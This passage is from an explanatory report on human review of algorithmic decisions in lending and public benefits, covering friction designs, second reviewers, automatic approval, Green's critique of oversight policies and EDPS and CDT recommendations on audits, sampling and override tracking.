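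They argue that the longer wait and less consistent process under abstention are themselves a disadvantage, and that the bank would have to explain why it could not recalibrate its model or use friction. A claimant challenging friction would need evidence that the flags led to worse outcomes for the group. Friction also keeps information that might help the officer. They therefore consider it legally preferable, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions. Their argument is a legal analysis of a hypothetical lender and does not rest on an experiment or a court ruling on either design.

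Friction could do most harm when the system cautiously predicts that an applicant will repay and the officer refuses anyway. The officer may know something relevant, be prejudiced, or be wary of the flag. Sargeant and colleagues cite a study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. Because the study examined judges, it is weaker evidence about loan officers. Green cites other research in which American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

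A British lender that adds a reviewer to avoid the safeguards for solely automated decisions therefore also risks a discrimination claim if the reviewer overrides the system in a biased way.

A benefits agency also has a duty to consider equality in advance. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the court did not require proof that it was. An agency that buys a system with uncertainty flags should therefore find out beforehand which groups' cases it will flag most often.

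### Making acceptance harder

Friction can also be a delay, a requirement to give a reason, or a question about why the recommendation might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that such questions reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. An office that introduces these designs should expect staff to look for shortcuts.

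Warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings helped laypeople avoid adopting an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. In the Joint Research Centre's lending experiment, however, professionals still followed a discriminatory system despite being warned.

Making answers easier to check may help more. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. For the claimant with a lodger, a link to the rental contract beside the fraud flag would probably help more than a box that reads "Are you sure?"

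People can also get used to warnings. If 40 of every 100 files carry a yellow flag, caseworkers may soon stop noticing it. Caseworkers who must give reasons can end up pasting in stock phrases, and requiring extra steps only when they disagree with the system encourages rubber-stamping.

### A second reviewer

In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. The second person can check the first person's decision (sequential review), or each can assess the case without knowing what the other decided (parallel review).

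If two reviewers work independently, each catches a share *d* of the errors, and either can stop a decision, together they catch:

**1 − (1 − d)²**

In Office B, reviewers corrected only 180 of the system's 1,000 errors (18%). A second independent reviewer would raise this to about 328 (33%), but the two would also reject about 90 correct recommendations instead of 45, unless somebody resolved their disagreements properly.

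In practice the gain may be much smaller. Two caseworkers who see the same wrong income will both approve the refusal. In a sequential review, the second may assume that the first read the file, while the first relies on the second to catch mistakes. The EDPS expects parallel review to reduce this influence, but gives no figures for how much either kind of review helps.

An agency could save money by asking caseworkers to refer only the cases they are unsure about to a colleague, but caseworkers may not refer them. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who had AI advice rarely suspended judgment, and paying them for accuracy changed this only slightly. A fixed trigger for referral, such as a large gap between two income records, does not depend on caseworkers noticing their own doubt.

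### Automatic approval and human refusal

Under another design, the system approves the clear cases and a person decides all the others. Nobody is refused without a human assessment, and staff spend no time confirming approvals. This reverses the pattern among the British recruiters, who read the best candidates' answers and glanced at the rest.

The German-style bank with 100 applications shows the cost, again assuming 40 minutes for a full assessment and one minute for a confirmation.

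| Arrangement | Full assessments | Staff time | Refusals that a person assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | 12 | 9.5 hours | 5 of 23 |
| A person decides every yellow and red application | 30 | 20 hours | All |
| Two people assess each of these separately | 60 | 40 hours | All |
| A person decides all 100 before seeing the light | 100 | 67 hours | All |

The second arrangement covers every refusal in less than a third of the time the last one needs, but it still doubles the bank's original workload. If the bank hires nobody, applicants will wait longer or officers will spend less time on each file.

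There seems to be little direct evidence on how reviewers behave under this design. One obvious risk is that the queue itself becomes a recommendation. If an officer receives only applications that the system did not approve, the officer knows the system did not approve them even if the screen hides the red light. The bank could mix in some unlabelled green applications, as the Dutch regulator suggests for risk selection.

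The bank or agency also has to define "approval" carefully. An automatic offer at a high interest rate, or a benefit award below the claimant's entitlement, can be an adverse decision. A wrong approval can also harm the recipient if an agency later demands the money back. The organisation still needs a legal basis for any automatic approvals that Article 22 covers.

As with abstention, some groups may wait for a person more often than others. The delay is easier to justify here if the alternative was an immediate automatic refusal, but a group whose applications always take a fortnight longer is still at a disadvantage.

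### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green doubts that better review arrangements can solve the underlying problem. He surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that such policies themselves cause harm because they make flawed systems seem safe to adopt. In his view, an agency that distrusts a system so much that it wants staff to override it regularly should improve the system or stop using it.

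Oversight policies also shift blame to the people who use the algorithm. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

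Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system before using it. It would first rule out uses that violate fundamental rights. It would then ask how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy system** | Mainly or only the system decides | People decide, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit |
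| **Untrustworthy system** | People decide, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Applying a fixed income limit for housing benefit requires little discretion, but a system that misreads one month's back pay is not trustworthy, so people should make the decision until the agency fixes the system. Deciding on a hardship payment requires more discretion, however accurate the system is.

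If an agency wants people and the system to work together, it must also show in advance that the oversight works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. These tests could include seeded cases. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One model is the 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

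This would put the burden of proof on the institution that has the information. An agency could no longer introduce a system first and leave claimants to discover that caseworkers can't correct it. But public approval can become a formality too, as when Arkansas kept its home-care formula by adopting an emergency rule. The experimental evidence is therefore the more valuable half of the proposal, and a bank could produce it without a public vote.

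### Why individual review still matters

A system that makes fewer mistakes on average may still be wrong about someone whose situation its designers did not foresee. Tests before launch cannot cover every unusual case, such as the German bank customer with a severance payment, but an employee who understands the payment can handle the case immediately.

Individual review also has value apart from accuracy. Green acknowledges the principle that government should respond to people's individual circumstances and cites research in which people found being evaluated by algorithms dehumanising. A claimant who explains why her father moved in with her may reasonably want someone to consider her explanation, even if the decision stays the same.

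She also needs a way to contest the result, and even the hearing that American due process guarantees may not give her one. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) reports that the officers who preside over benefits hearings often defer to the algorithm, or cannot reach a different result because the algorithm has displaced the other relevant criteria.

These are good reasons to keep a person who can hear new facts and act on them, but not to keep a caseworker who signs without looking. Green's proposal is compatible with most of this, since it leaves people the decisions that need discretion. The disagreement is over routine decisions by reliable systems, which Green would largely automate. A claimant with an unusual income would then have to request a review, and might go without money until it was finished.

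### Presuming that the process is automated

More practically, the EDPS advises presuming automation where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations. A bank that followed this advice would treat its system as if it operated alone. It could not count its loan officers' signatures as a safeguard until it had shown that those signatures were effective. The presumption does not itself make a decision solely automated under Article 22.

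Its main practical measures are:

- **External audits.** Auditors should examine how far reviewers depend on the system. One audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.
- **Sampling.** If an organisation can't review every decision, it should sample more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Sampling usually finds errors only after they have taken effect, and it misses people whose cases nobody picked.
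- **Attention checks.** Airport screening software inserts fictitious threats into X-ray images and tells staff at once whether they missed one. Caseworkers could get similar feedback.
- **Training on failures.** Reviewers should practise on examples of wrong recommendations, because research suggests that direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias.

The paper also endorses *institutionalised distrust*, Johann Laux's idea that organisations should plan for reviewers who are mistaken or biased. They might rotate supervisors, let several people decide, publish test results and ensure that affected people can go to court. Many of these measures check the reviewers and their managers as well as the system.

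### Recommendations for American benefits agencies

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote their report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. Like Green, they first ask whether an agency should use an algorithm at all. They admit that existing research does not establish concretely which kind of oversight works best for benefits.

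Agencies are advised to add staff and oversight time as the number of algorithmic decisions rises. They should include that expense when they calculate what a system will save. They should also show caseworkers the claimant's original information beside the system's interpretation of it, and experiment with withholding the system's output until the caseworker has made a first judgment.

Agencies should track when and why staff override the system and investigate any sudden drop in overrides. They should also correct recurring errors at the source. If an algorithm regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should change the algorithm instead of expecting caseworkers to adjust every case. This would help people whose caseworkers would have missed the error. To do this, senior staff need access to technical experts who do not work for the supplier.

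The paper recommends that benefits recipients take part before an agency buys a system and for as long as the agency uses it. Recipients should have formal powers, at least to obtain information, and agencies should pay them for the work without counting the money against their benefits. A recipient is more likely than a caseworker to notice, for example, that a matched record belongs to somebody else.

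Agencies should also be able to return quickly to human-only decisions if a system fails, so they need to keep enough people who can do the work without it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming applicants eligible if a shortage of reviewers delays decisions. Applicants would then have money while they waited, and the agency would bear the cost of its backlog. The agency would need to decide in advance whether it could reclaim those payments, because otherwise applicants might later find that they owe the money back.
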